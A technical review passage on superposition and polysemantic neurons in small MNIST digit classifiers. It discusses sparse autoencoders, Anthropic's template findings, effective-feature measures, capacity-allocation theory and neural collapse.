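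The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate how strongly each feature is present. If an entry's direction has length 1 and the layer's activation along it is a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ at 0.1, a feature of strength 1 is recorded as 0.95, and features weaker than 0.05 are recorded as 0. The directions need a fixed length, because otherwise halving every z and doubling every d would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Implementations therefore often normalise them, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning.

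An SAE can also undo superposition, because D can exceed N. In the earlier example of two features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, a dictionary with the directions +1 and −1 recovers both features except when they occur together. For this reason, the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) presents SAEs as a proposed solution to polysemantic neurons.

This makes an SAE a natural test for digit classifiers. If the hypothetical neuron that is active on 3s, 5s and 8s has three meanings, an SAE might find three entries, one for each meaning, that all include this neuron. Finding readable entries in a layer of unreadable neurons would suggest that the layer already represented those features. If the entries were unreadable too, it could mean either that the network has no readable features or that the SAE missed them.

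*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. The upper and lower loops of an 8 occur together, but a 9 has only the upper loop and a 6 only the lower, so the data give an SAE some chance of telling the two loops apart.

### Anthropic's MNIST networks

Anthropic's interpretability team began its work on sparse dictionaries with MNIST classifiers, expecting them to be easier than language models. The classifiers were harder than expected, and the team moved on to language models. Adam Jermyn and four colleagues described their findings in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (January 2024), a collection of short notes. They asked readers to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

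The networks were ReLU MLPs with one to three layers of 16 to 64 neurons. The team tried several dictionary-learning algorithms with a range of settings. The dictionary entries often looked readable and belonged to a single digit. A digit often had several entries, each matching a slightly different way of drawing it. This suggested that the networks classify an image by comparing it with a set of templates.

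The entries' effects on the output also matched what they responded to. In the last hidden layer, an entry with activation z and direction d adds z(V_k · d) to the score for digit k, where V_k is that digit's row of output weights. An entry for 0s raised the probability of 0. The team considered this match the strongest evidence that the entries were real features.

The team had also thought it might find parts of digits, such as edges, lines or loops in different positions, which it would expect in the early layers of a CNN. It saw only templates. The note gives no counts, so the fraction of readable entries is unknown.

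It would make sense for a hidden layer to learn a stock of templates, since a linear classifier is limited to one per digit. Templates would also suit superposition. In the example of two features in one number, errors occur only when both features are present. An image shows only one digit, so a template for a 2 and a template for a 7 should never both apply, and storing both in one number would cause no errors, however common the two digits were.

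The number of dimensions saved grows with the number of templates. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle need only two dimensions. If exactly one template is present at strength 1, its projection onto its own direction is 1 and its projection onto each neighbouring direction is cos 36°, or about 0.81. Subtracting 0.81 before a ReLU leaves 0.19 for the correct template and nothing for the others. With 100 templates on the same circle, the correct one would be left with only 0.002, so even slight noise would cause mistakes.

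Each image shows only one digit, but it can resemble several templates to different degrees. A hastily drawn 4 may partly match a template for 9, and a 7 with a faint bar falls between two templates for 7.

### Templates or clusters of similar images

Anthropic was unsure whether the dictionary entries were features of the network or just clusters of similar data points. MNIST contains many near-duplicates, such as upright 1s or narrow 0s, and their activations will be similar in almost any network. A sparse autoencoder can lower its loss by giving each such group an entry, whether or not the classifier uses that grouping.

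The matching effects on the output do not settle this. An entry's direction could simply be the average activation, h̄, of a cluster of 0s. The scores are Vh + c, so Vh̄ + c is the cluster's average score for each digit. If the network classifies these images correctly, the highest of those averages belongs to 0. Apart from the constants c, the averaged direction therefore gives 0 the highest score, as a true template would. The output effects rule out entries unrelated to classification, but they do not rule out cluster averages.

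Dictionaries trained on MNIST images without a classifier also contain templates when few entries can be active at once. In *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, Makhzani and Frey (2013) trained an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units, keeping only the k largest activations for each image. With k at 100, the units represented very local patterns; at 40, longer strokes; and at 10, patterns so global that they no longer divided a digit into parts. When k was small, the first few epochs of training also assigned units to groups of images, much as the clustering method k-means does.

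Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compared SAEs that reproduced MNIST images equally well. Wide dictionaries with very few active entries contained nearly whole digits, while narrow ones with many active entries contained small fragments. Dictionaries between these extremes contained strokes that several digits could share. They gave the shortest description of the data, counting the bits needed to specify which entries were active and how strongly. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue for choosing SAEs by description length, because selecting for sparsity alone leads to ever wider dictionaries that memorise examples.

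The sparsity penalty that makes SAEs useful could also lead them to turn a network's strokes into templates. Suppose a classifier represents two strokes along perpendicular directions, and both are present at strength 1. Separate entries for the strokes have a total activation of 2, while a single entry for the combination has an activation of 1.41. A penalty on total activation therefore favors the combined entry, and the loss doesn't penalize adding it to the dictionary. The combined entry also reduces the number of active entries. If each stroke appears in 30% of images and both appear in 20%, separate entries average 0.6 active per image. Adding an entry for the pair, and using the other two only when a stroke appears alone, lowers this to 0.4.

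The design of the SAE also affects what its entries represent. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) compares five types trained on MNIST images, each with 1,000 entries and about ten active at a time. The type with a plain ReLU, which typically uses the penalty described above, learned entries that resembled full digits. The other four mostly learned pen strokes. One of these four selects entries one at a time, subtracting each entry's contribution before looking for the next. Its most frequently used entries were strokes, but those with the highest average activation looked like clean, idealised digits.

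Templates can appear even when the model is not trained to reconstruct the image. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) used an objective similar to a clustering model's. It required each image to match at least one component, with additional terms to keep components from becoming inactive or duplicating one another. The components came to resemble digit prototypes.

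These experiments show that an SAE can produce templates without a classifier that uses them, but not that this happened in Anthropic's networks, whose activations may be structured differently from the images. The team also saw no strokes with any of the several algorithms it tried, which is some evidence that the SAE's design isn't the whole explanation, although the note does not list the algorithms. Fitting the same dictionaries to MLPs with random weights would be a simple control. If templates appeared there too, they would probably reflect how the images are grouped rather than anything the networks had learned.

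### The missing elbow

Anthropic had hoped the reconstruction error would give clearer evidence of how many features a layer represents. If a layer represents exactly 200 features, the error should fall quickly as the dictionary grows towards 200 entries and then level off, producing a bend, or elbow, in the plot. Anthropic found no elbow when it varied the number of entries or the sparsity.

A low error required either a dictionary comparable in size to the data set or many active entries on each image. With 60,000 entries, an SAE could give every training image its own, which would reproduce the data without explaining anything. A network might itself store individual data points as features, but a dictionary this large would look the same either way. If many entries are active on each image, no entry can be understood without considering the others, which was the original problem with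 the neurons.

The missing elbow is weaker evidence against real features than it may seem. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, describe two ways in which the error can fall smoothly even though the features are real. In the simpler one, some features are much more common than others. If the i-th most common feature appears with a probability proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and each new dictionary entry captures the next most common feature, the remaining reducible loss shrinks in proportion to D^(−α), where D is the number of entries. With α at 0.5, each doubling of the dictionary removes about 29% of the remaining reducible loss, so the curve has no elbow.

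A smooth curve can also come from features that vary continuously. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, a single two-dimensional feature. As they added entries, each entry covered a shorter arc and the loss kept falling slightly, until dozens of entries shared the circle. Handwriting slant is plausibly another such feature. An SAE could have separate entries for 1s at ten different angles, which a researcher might mistake for ten templates.

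But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not divide up the shape this way, and the loss levelled off early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real networks resemble. Stroke thickness probably changes the length of a digit's activation vector as well as its direction, so it is hard to guess which case applies to MNIST.

### Foote's change to the loss

If clusters and combinations are the problem, one remedy is to change the SAE's loss. In *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, Foote (2024) added a term that penalises an entry for responding to different images for different reasons. The classifier was an MLP with one hidden layer of 64 neurons, trained for three epochs to 94.0% accuracy, and the SAE had 512 entries.

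The term uses the vector h ⊙ w, whose elements are each hidden neuron's activation times the entry's weight for that neuron. The entry's activation is the ReLU of the sum of these products plus the entry's constant. The products are therefore the same kind of breakdown as the pixel contributions w_j x_j that could distinguish a shared stroke from three separate meanings. If two images activate an entry through the same neurons, their vectors point in similar directions.

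For each entry, Foote kept a running average, h_avg, of the layer's activations on images that had activated it. The additional loss is the sum, over images and their active entries, of

1 − cos(h_avg ⊙ w, h ⊙ w)

where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. This is zero when an image activates the entry in the same way as earlier images did. The term came into effect after 200 training steps, about 40% of the single epoch for which the SAE was trained.

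| | Standard SAE | With the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance between an entry's lists | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Maximum distance between an entry's lists | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Entries never active on the training set | 23.8% | 3.7% |
| Reconstruction error | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Entries active per image | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Loss of accuracy when the copy replaces the layer | 1.5 points | 4.6 points |

The distances and the number of dead entries fell, but the error, sparsity and accuracy got worse. The added term penalises almost exactly these distances, so their decrease is not independent evidence of readability. Foote tentatively judged the new entries easier to interpret, based on an informal impression. The drop in dead entries is more surprising because the term applies only to active entries, and Foote has no tested explanation for it.

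Both dictionaries reduce the classifier's accuracy. When the standard SAE's reconstruction replaces the hidden layer's activations, the classifier gets 92.5% of test images right, compared with about 92% for a classifier with no hidden layer. The reconstruction therefore loses most of the two-point advantage that the hidden layer provided. With the added term, accuracy falls to 89.4%, below that of the linear classifier. Even if every entry in a dictionary is readable, the dictionary could still omit the part of the computation that made the network hard to read. Foote trained each SAE for only one epoch, so longer training might recover some of the lost accuracy.

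The entries were also very unevenly active. If an average image activates 2.4% of the standard SAE's entries, the average entry is active on 240 of MNIST's 10,000 test images, but Foote reports that a typical entry was active on only 7. A few entries must therefore account for most of the activity, while many others respond to a handful of images each, as one would expect from small clusters. With the added term, the number of images for a typical entry rose to 32.

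One of the new entries responds to lines or curves across the middle of the image, especially towards the left and right edges. It raises the probability of 9, 6 and 4, and to a lesser extent 7 and 8. This makes it much more like a part shared by several digits than a template for one. It is only one example, from a network about as wide as Anthropic's widest, but it suggests that the absence of parts in Anthropic's dictionaries may not hold for small MLPs in general.

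### Counting effective features

An SAE can also supply a number for how much superposition a layer has. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, start by adding up each entry's activation over many images. Dividing by the total for all entries gives the entry's share, p_i. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

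F = exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Suppose a layer of two neurons has three active entries, with shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The entropy is 0.5 ln 2 + 2 × 0.25 ln 4, or about 1.04, so F is about 2.8. Dividing by the number of neurons gives F/N = 1.4. Bereska and colleagues interpret any value above 1 as superposition, because the layer then has more effective features than neurons.

Three equal shares would give F = 3, while shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 would give about 1.1. Entries that are rarely or weakly active add little to F, so F is usually smaller than the number of entries, D, and can never exceed it. For the digit classifiers, Bereska and colleagues used SAEs with four times as many entries as the layer had neurons, so F/N could not exceed 4.

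In a test of the superposition measure on 100 toy models that stored 20 known features in five neurons, values obtained through sparse autoencoders (SAEs) correlated at 0.94 with values calculated from the models' weights. This is good evidence that the measure can track superposition when features are separate and sparse, as they were by design in those models.

This is less reassuring for digits, because the same doubts about templates and clusters apply to the measure. If eight entries each cover an equal part of a circle of activations, F is 8 and F/N is 4 in a two-neuron layer, even though the circle is one continuous feature that fits in two dimensions without interference. Similarly, a 16-neuron layer with 40 equally active entries would have F/N = 2.5 whether the entries were templates or arbitrary groups of similar images. Bereska and colleagues recommend using F to compare networks,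 not as a literal count of features.

### Effective features under adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test a suggestion from earlier work that training a network to resist attacks should reduce superposition, because an attacker might exploit the interference between overlapping features. This adversarial training uses images that an algorithm has altered slightly to cause mistakes. They set the maximum change to a pixel, ε, to 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, where 1 is the difference between black and white.

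For each network, they fitted a line to F against ε and divided the slope by the network's F at ε = 0. A normalised slope of −2 means that F has fallen by 60% at ε = 0.3.

The experiment on width used MNIST and networks with a single hidden layer. The MLPs had 8, 32, 128 or 512 units and the CNNs had 8, 16, 32 or 64 filters. Adversarial training reduced F in the narrowest networks, whether the task had two classes or ten, but increased it in the widest, even with ten classes. Across the combined results, the normalised slope rose by 0.220 ± 0.037 per unit of log width (p < 0.001). If the logarithm is natural, as the paper's figures for larger networks imply, going from 8 to 512 units adds about 0.9 to the slope. At ε = 0.3, this changes F by roughly 27% of its starting value.

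A separate experiment varied the difficulty of the task, using both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The MLPs had hidden layers of 128, 64 and 32 units, and the CNNs had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 filters. Adversarial training increased F to as much as twice its starting value with two classes, but reduced it by up to 60% with ten, particularly in early layers. Each step up a four-point scale of difficulty, from two classes to ten, changed the slope by −0.745 ± 0.122 (p < 0.001). At ε = 0.3, the difference between the easiest and hardest tasks was therefore about 67% of the starting F, considerably more than the difference between the narrowest and widest MLPs.

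Slopes were also lower for Fashion-MNIST than for MNIST, by 1.467 on average (p = 0.047). Bereska and colleagues report an uncertainty of 0.156 for this difference, but their t value of −2.405 implies a standard error of about 0.61, so the difference is less certain than they report. The evidence is weaker for MLPs in general, with p values of around 0.09, compared with below 0.02 in comparable CNN experiments. In some networks, F did not change linearly with ε. It rose at ε = 0.1 and then fell below its starting value at ε = 0.3.

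The results show that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues propose that networks with spare capacity gain features that defend against attacks, while networks without it lose features.

The width experiment does not support the view that narrow networks have unreadable neurons because they pack in more features. Every slope is relative to the network's own starting point, and the paper does not report F or F/N at ε = 0 for the different widths. For example, suppose a 512-unit MLP starts at F = 400 and rises to 500. An 8-unit MLP that starts at 12 and falls to 8 would begin with more effective features per neuron than the wide network (1.5 against 0.8). One that starts at 6 and falls to 4 would begin with slightly fewer, but its normalised slope would be the same as that of the other 8-unit network.

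Publishing the starting values would help, but comparing them across widths would need care. If all the activations in a layer double and the SAE's reconstruction scales with them, the squared error quadruples but the penalty only doubles, so the same λ enforces less sparsity. Layers of different widths may well have activations of different sizes, and adversarial training may change those sizes too. Unless the activations are rescaled before the SAE is fitted, part of any difference in F could come from the penalty rather than from the number of features the network represents.

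## A theory of how limited capacity is shared among features

The measurements by Bereska and colleagues leave open whether narrow digit classifiers pack more features into each neuron than wide ones, but there is a theoretical argument that they should. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats the dimensions of a layer as a fixed capacity and works out which division of it among features gives the lowest loss.

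### A feature's share of a dimension

The theory begins with a list of known features. Feature i has a strength x_i on each input, and a matrix W converts all the strengths into the values that enter D neurons. Column i of the matrix, W_i, is the direction in which feature i moves those values. The capacity of feature i is

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

The numerator depends only on the length of the feature's own direction. The denominator contains the same term plus the squared overlap with every other feature. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others therefore has a capacity of 1, and any overlap lowers it. A feature with no direction has a capacity of 0. Scherlis and colleagues prove that the capacities in a layer add up to at most D, which is why they describe capacity as a fraction of a dimension.

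In the earlier example of two features stored in one number, h = f₁ − f₂, the directions are +1 and −1, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Shortening the direction of f₂ to −0.5 changes the capacities to 0.8 for f₁ and 0.2 for f₂. If two features point the same way in a layer of two neurons, each has a capacity of one half and one dimension goes unused.

For uncorrelated features of equal variance, C_i is also the squared correlation between the feature and its linear readout, W_i · h. But a readout with a ReLU can do better, so capacity does not measure how well a network can recover a feature. In an example from Shi and colleagues, three features spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane each have a capacity of 2/3. When only one is present, a ReLU readout recovers it exactly, but when all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and no readout can distinguish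 the result from an empty input.

### The allocation rule

Assume that giving a feature more capacity never raises the loss. The lowest loss then uses the whole budget, and the only question is how to divide it. Suppose extra capacity for feature A would lower the loss at a rate of 5 per unit, and extra capacity for feature B at a rate of 3. Moving a little capacity from B to A would lower the loss, so this division can't be the best one. At the optimum, all features with a fractional capacity must have the same rate, r:

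−∂L/∂C_i = r if C_i is between 0 and 1

−∂L/∂C_i ≥ r if C_i = 1

−∂L/∂C_i ≤ r if C_i = 0

The inequalities cover features whose capacity is at a limit, either 0 or 1. An important feature may still have a high rate at a capacity of 1, but its capacity can't increase any further. An unimportant feature may have such a low rate that it receives no capacity.

The rule leads to sharing only if returns diminish, meaning each extra unit of capacity given to a feature helps less than the one before. If returns increase, it is better to give one feature a full dimension before starting on another, so every feature gets a whole dimension or none.

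### A model with an exact solution

To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues study a network whose neurons square their inputs. The task is regression, with the target

y = Σ_i v_i x_i²

where v_i is the importance of feature i. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the features and squares it, and the network adds up the results and a constant. The features are independent, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the loss is the squared error.

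If one neuron handles two features, it computes (x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂. The 2x₁x₂ term is an error, because the answer should contain only the squares. This error is zero unless both features are present, so sharing a neuron does little harm when both are rare.

The expected loss makes this precise. Writing n_i for W_i · W_i and k for the average of x_i⁴, it is

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

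The first sum penalises wrong weights on the squares, and the other penalises unwanted products. By the definition of capacity, the overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to n_i²(1/C_i − 1), so the loss becomes

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (n_i − v_i)² + 2 Σ_i n_i² (1/C_i − 1)

All the interference that a feature suffers now appears through its own capacity, which is what makes the model solvable.

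The number k is the kurtosis of a feature, which is high when most of the variance comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Suppose a feature equals +a or −a with total probability p, and 0 otherwise. A variance of 1 requires a² = 1/p, which gives k = pa⁴ = 1/p, so a kurtosis of 13 means that the feature is present in one input in 13. This estimate depends on how the feature's strength varies when it is present. If its values are spread evenly between −a and +a, k is 9/(5p), and a kurtosis of 13 means that the feature is present in about one input in seven.

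Once n_i has its best value, the rate at which capacity lowers the loss is

−∂L/∂C_i = 2 [(k − 1)v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)]²

If the kurtosis k is above 3, the denominator grows with C_i, so returns diminish. The rate is constant when k is 3 and rises with C_i when k is below 3. Sharing therefore brings no gain when k is 3 or less, and the D most important features each get a full dimension while the rest get none.

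Two features of importance 1 and a single neuron are enough to check this. Assigning the neuron to one feature and dropping the other gives a loss of k − 1, while the best shared solution gives a loss of 4(k − 1)/(k + 1). When k is 13, these losses are 12 and about 3.4, so sharing is far better. When k is 3, both are 2. When k is 2, dropping a feature is better, with a loss of 1 compared to 1.33 for sharing.

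For k above 3, the general solution is

C_i = [(k − 1)/(k − 3)] · (v_i / t) − 2/(k − 3)

with results above 1 cut to 1 and negative results raised to 0. The threshold t takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to D. Features more important than t get a whole dimension, and those less important than 2t/(k − 1) get none.

### Six features in one to six neurons

For example, six features with a kurtosis of 13 might share three neurons. If one has importance 2 and the other five have importance 1, the threshold is t = 2. The more important feature gets a capacity of 1.2 × 2/2 − 0.2 = 1, and each of the others gets 1.2 × 1/2 − 0.2 = 0.4. The total is 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3, which equals the number of neurons.

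With five neurons, the important feature cannot take more than one dimension, so the other five share the remaining four equally, at 0.8 each. With six neurons, every feature gets its own dimension. The same formulas give the rest of this table, which also shows the loss if each neuron could represent only one feature.

| Neurons | Capacity of the important feature | Capacity of each other feature | Loss with sharing | Loss without sharing |
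|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 42.5 | 60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 22.5 | 48 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 12 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 12 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under this theory, features share dimensions more in narrower layers. For the same task, each neuron removed leaves the less important features with a smaller fraction of a dimension, so they have more interference.

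The argument holds only for a fixed set of features, which matters for Olah's ranking. InceptionV1 has far more neurons than a digit classifier, but it also needs far more features to sort photographs into a thousand classes. The theory depends on the ratio of useful features to neurons, which nobody knows for either network. A digit classifier with 300 hidden units would have to share them among features only if it had more than 300 features worth representing.

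Sharing also depends on the features being rare. If the six features had a kurtosis of 2, three neurons would represent the important feature and two others, each in its own dimension, and leave out the remaining three. The narrow layer would be less accurate, but its features would not interfere with each other.

### Storing features instead of computing with them

Scherlis and colleagues were building on Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the Anthropic paper that first demonstrated superposition in trained networks. Its main model performs no computation except to compress a list of features and recover it:

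h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

There are n features and fewer than n entries in h. Each feature is absent with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance.

Elhage and colleagues trained this model to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When every feature was always present, the model stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and ignored the others. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

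Rarity makes such a difference because of the ReLU. If only feature i is present, at strength 1, feature j's readout receives W_j · W_i + b_j and should output zero. A negative overlap causes no error because the ReLU removes it. A slightly negative constant b_j removes small positive overlaps too, although it also weakens the readout of j when j is present. Serious errors mostly occur when two or more features are present at once. With five features, only 16% of non-empty inputs contain exactly one feature if each is present half the time, compared with 80% if each is present a tenth of the time.

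Without the ReLU, the model never gains from storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also defined a "feature dimensionality", which in their trained models with equally important features clusters at simple fractions, such as 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Shi and colleagues show that feature dimensionality is the same quantity as capacity.

In both models, rare features encourage sharing, but the models differ in many other ways. Scherlis and colleagues compared them with six features and three dimensions. In the compression model, a feature could still share its dimension even when orders of magnitude more important than the rest, whereas in the quadratic model it would have had a dimension to itself. The quadratic model also spreads all its shared features over one large group of dimensions, while the compression model tends to form small, mutually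 perpendicular groups. This difference would affect readability, because a suitable choice of neurons can limit each one to a few features if the groups are small, but every neuron in a large group is likely to mix many.

The quadratic model and the compression model also give different results as a layer narrows. In the quadratic model, equally important features with a kurtosis above 3 always divide the dimensions equally, however few dimensions there are. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the compression model on 10,000 equally important and frequent features, with an average of 50 present per input. Wide layers represented every feature. Below a critical width, some features got directions of normal length and the rest got directions of almost zero length, even though nothing in the data distinguished them.

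Leaving a feature out adds the same loss at any layer width, while representing it adds more loss as the layer narrows and interference gets worse. Below some width, leaving it out adds less loss, so the layer drops it. The layers in this experiment always represented more features than they had dimensions, but the number of features per dimension peaked near the critical width and was lower in narrower layers.

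Guo and colleagues find that the critical width grows in proportion to E ln(n/E), where n is the total number of features and E is the average number present. For a digit classifier with 200 features, five of them present in a typical image, the critical width would be about 18 neurons times a constant of order one. This is only a rough guide because the formula is meant for much larger numbers. But it is within the range of widths of the narrow MNIST networks that Anthropic found hard to interpret, so networks like these could be on either side of the peak.

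### Capacity and the neurons themselves

The worked example ends with six neurons and a capacity of 1 for every feature, which sounds like six monosemantic neurons. It need not be. Two neurons can compute x₁² + x₂² with one feature each, or they can compute

((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² + ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

which comes to the same thing because the unwanted products cancel. This is the earlier case of two perpendicular features at 45 degrees to the neurons. Both neurons are mixed, yet each feature has a capacity of 1.

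Rotating all the directions together leaves every overlap W_i · W_j, and therefore every capacity, unchanged. In the quadratic model, it also leaves the output unchanged, so training does not favor neurons that represent one feature over neurons that represent several. Capacity therefore reflects the overlap between features but not their misalignment with the neurons. An online post, *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, lists three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition: this misalignment, features that do not correspond to directions, and representations that do not consist of features at all. Random initial weights can also happen to make a network represent two features with one neuron.

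Bereska and colleagues have some experimental evidence for distinguishing the two ideas. They trained small MLPs on an artificial task with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic, because features have to be spread over several neurons to remain available when some are off. In their experiments, however, dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. They suggest that storing each feature in several places leaves less room for others.

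A digit classifier applies a ReLU to each neuron separately, so rotating its hidden layer would change what it computes. This gives training a reason to line features up with neurons, though not a guarantee that it will. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect by adding a ReLU to the hidden layer of their compression model, with ten features and five neurons. For each level of rarity they trained 1,000 networks and examined the one with the lowest loss:

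| Share of inputs in which each feature is present | Neurons in the best network |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | All five monosemantic |
| 20% to 50% | Three monosemantic, two sharing three features |
| 15% | Two monosemantic, three sharing five features |
| 12% | One monosemantic, four sharing six features |
| 5% to 8% | All five polysemantic, representing eight features |

So clean neurons can appear even with twice as many features as neurons, provided the features are frequent. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that copying features does not require a ReLU in the hidden layer, and that the network avoids using it when possible. A digit classifier depends on its ReLUs, so the experiment's percentages may not carry over. But if frequent features made digit classifiers hard to read, the cause would be something this model leaves out.

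### How common are the features of digits?

Applying this theory to MNIST requires a list of features, and no such list exists. The formula for capacity uses the columns of W, which in the first layer of an MLP correspond to pixels, so it measures how capacity is shared among pixels rather than among loops or strokes. For example, 784 pixels sharing 300 neurons have an average capacity of at most 0.38.

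We can still ask which kinds of feature should share capacity. A feature that is either on or off, and is present in a fraction p of images, has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3 after its mean is subtracted. This is above 3 only if the feature is present in fewer than about 21% of images or more than about 79%.

If the ten digits are equally common, a closed loop that appears in every 0, 6, 8 and 9 is present in 40% of images and has a kurtosis of 1.2. The lower-right curve shared by 3, 5 and 8 is present in 30% and has a kurtosis of 1.8. Both values are well below 3, so in the quadratic model each feature would get a whole dimension or nothing. A template that matches 2% of images, such as one for a 7 with a bar, has a kurtosis of 48 and would readily share a dimension with other features.

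The 21% cut-off is only a rough guide because it depends on the model and the distribution of feature values. In the same model, the cut-off is 33% for features that have a fixed size and are equally often positive and negative, and 60% for features with evenly spread values. It was 50% in the example of two features stored in one number. A curve present in 30% of images is above the first cut-off but below the other three. Under all of these assumptions, a template is a much better candidate for sharing than a stroke found in several digits.

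A dense representation, with many neurons active for every image, can come from either rare or frequent features. Rare features can produce one if each is spread over many neurons, as the shared features are in the quadratic model. If the features are frequent, the theory predicts that a layer with too little capacity for all of them will drop some rather than make them share capacity, so polysemantic neurons would need another explanation.

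Besides misalignment, another possible explanation is that the network merges features. Elhage and colleagues trained their compression model on pairs of features that always occurred together. When the features were frequent and dimensions were scarce, the model stored the sum of each pair and ignored the difference. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath in which even independent features can merge if both are frequent and important. Strokes in digits are strongly correlated, so merging may also occur in digit classifiers. A network that merged the strokes of an upright 4 would have a direction that looks like a template for a 4, and a researcher could not easily tell whether the network had ever represented the strokes separately.

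There is also some evidence from trained networks that frequent features tend not to share dimensions. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences and compressed their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. The number of effective features per dimension rose to about 1 and stopped there. Compressing further removed features, and eventually the networks failed at the task. Bereska and colleagues think the number probably stopped at about 1 because these tasks use much the same features on every input, so two features could rarely share a dimension without interfering.

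### Digit classes exclude one another

The kurtosis rule assumes independent features, but digit classes never occur together. Like the templates for a 2 and a 7 discussed earlier, two classes can share a neuron without interfering, because the unwanted product x₁x₂ is always zero. Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect in the compression model, where mutually exclusive features tend to point in opposite directions. Strokes can share neurons this way much less, since a single digit contains several of them.

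The loss is different too. The quadratic model has to match a number, so any interference counts as an error, whereas a classifier can tolerate some interference as long as the correct digit still scores highest.

Theory for classifiers has developed separately, around neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho discovered and named in 2020. If training continues until the loss is close to zero, the last hidden layer gives nearly the same activations for every image of a class. When the classes are equally common, these class averages, measured from their overall mean, point as far apart as possible, and so do the output weights. For ten digits in nine or more dimensions, the directions for any two digits have a cosine of −1/9.

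By the capacity formula, each digit then has a capacity of 1/(1 + 9/81), or 0.9. In the quadratic model, extra dimensions would raise this to 1. Here it stays at 0.9 however wide the layer is, because adding the same number to all ten scores does not change the softmax output, so ten classes need only nine dimensions. Overlapping directions therefore do not always mean that a classifier has too few dimensions.

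*Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (Alcala, Andreeva and colleagues, 2026) analyzes somewhat narrower layers, which for ten digits means five to eight dimensions. The best arrangements divide the classes into groups. Classes in the same group point away from one another, and classes in different groups are perpendicular. In five dimensions there are five opposite pairs, so each digit has a capacity of one half. In eight dimensions there are two groups, with either five digits in each or eight in one and two in the other, depending on how sharply the softmax separates the scores. The paper extends a more general theory from *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) by Jiang, Qu and colleagues, who also checked their theory in practical networks.

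*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (2023) describes a CNN trained on MNIST with only two dimensions in its last layer. The ten classes were almost evenly spaced around a circle, which corresponds to a capacity of 0.2 each. This is direct evidence that this kind of sharing happens in a digit classifier when the layer is narrow enough.

But classes run short of room only in a very narrow layer. Anthropic's MNIST networks had 16 to 64 neurons per layer, more than enough for ten classes, so such a shortage cannot explain their polysemantic neurons. Any shortage would have to involve finer features, such as templates or strokes, which this theory does not cover. Complete collapse would even erase those features from the last layer, since every 7 would produce the same activations with or without a bar. Anthropic's dictionaries contained several templates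 for a single digit, which suggests that its networks had not collapsed completely.

The proofs by Alcala and colleagues also leave out parts of an ordinary digit classifier. They assume that activations have a fixed length and can point in any direction, and that the output layer has no biases. ReLU activations are never negative, so two classes can't have exactly opposite activations, and five ReLU neurons could not produce the five opposite pairs.

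Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained classifiers with this kind of bottleneck on an artificial task where the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A network with 30 classes and 10 hidden dimensions still classified more than 95% of inputs correctly. The small input changes that caused mistakes were almost exactly those predicted from the overlaps between class directions (cosine similarity 0.96). The interference is therefore large enough to affect the network's behaviour, at least when an attacker looks for it.

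They also studied image classifiers without a bottleneck and found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can by itself confine the last layer's activations to a few dimensions. The D in the theory is then smaller than the number of neurons. For example, a digit classifier with 300 hidden units, trained with weight decay, might have to fit its features into far fewer than 300 dimensions.

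## Experiments on synthetic tasks with known features

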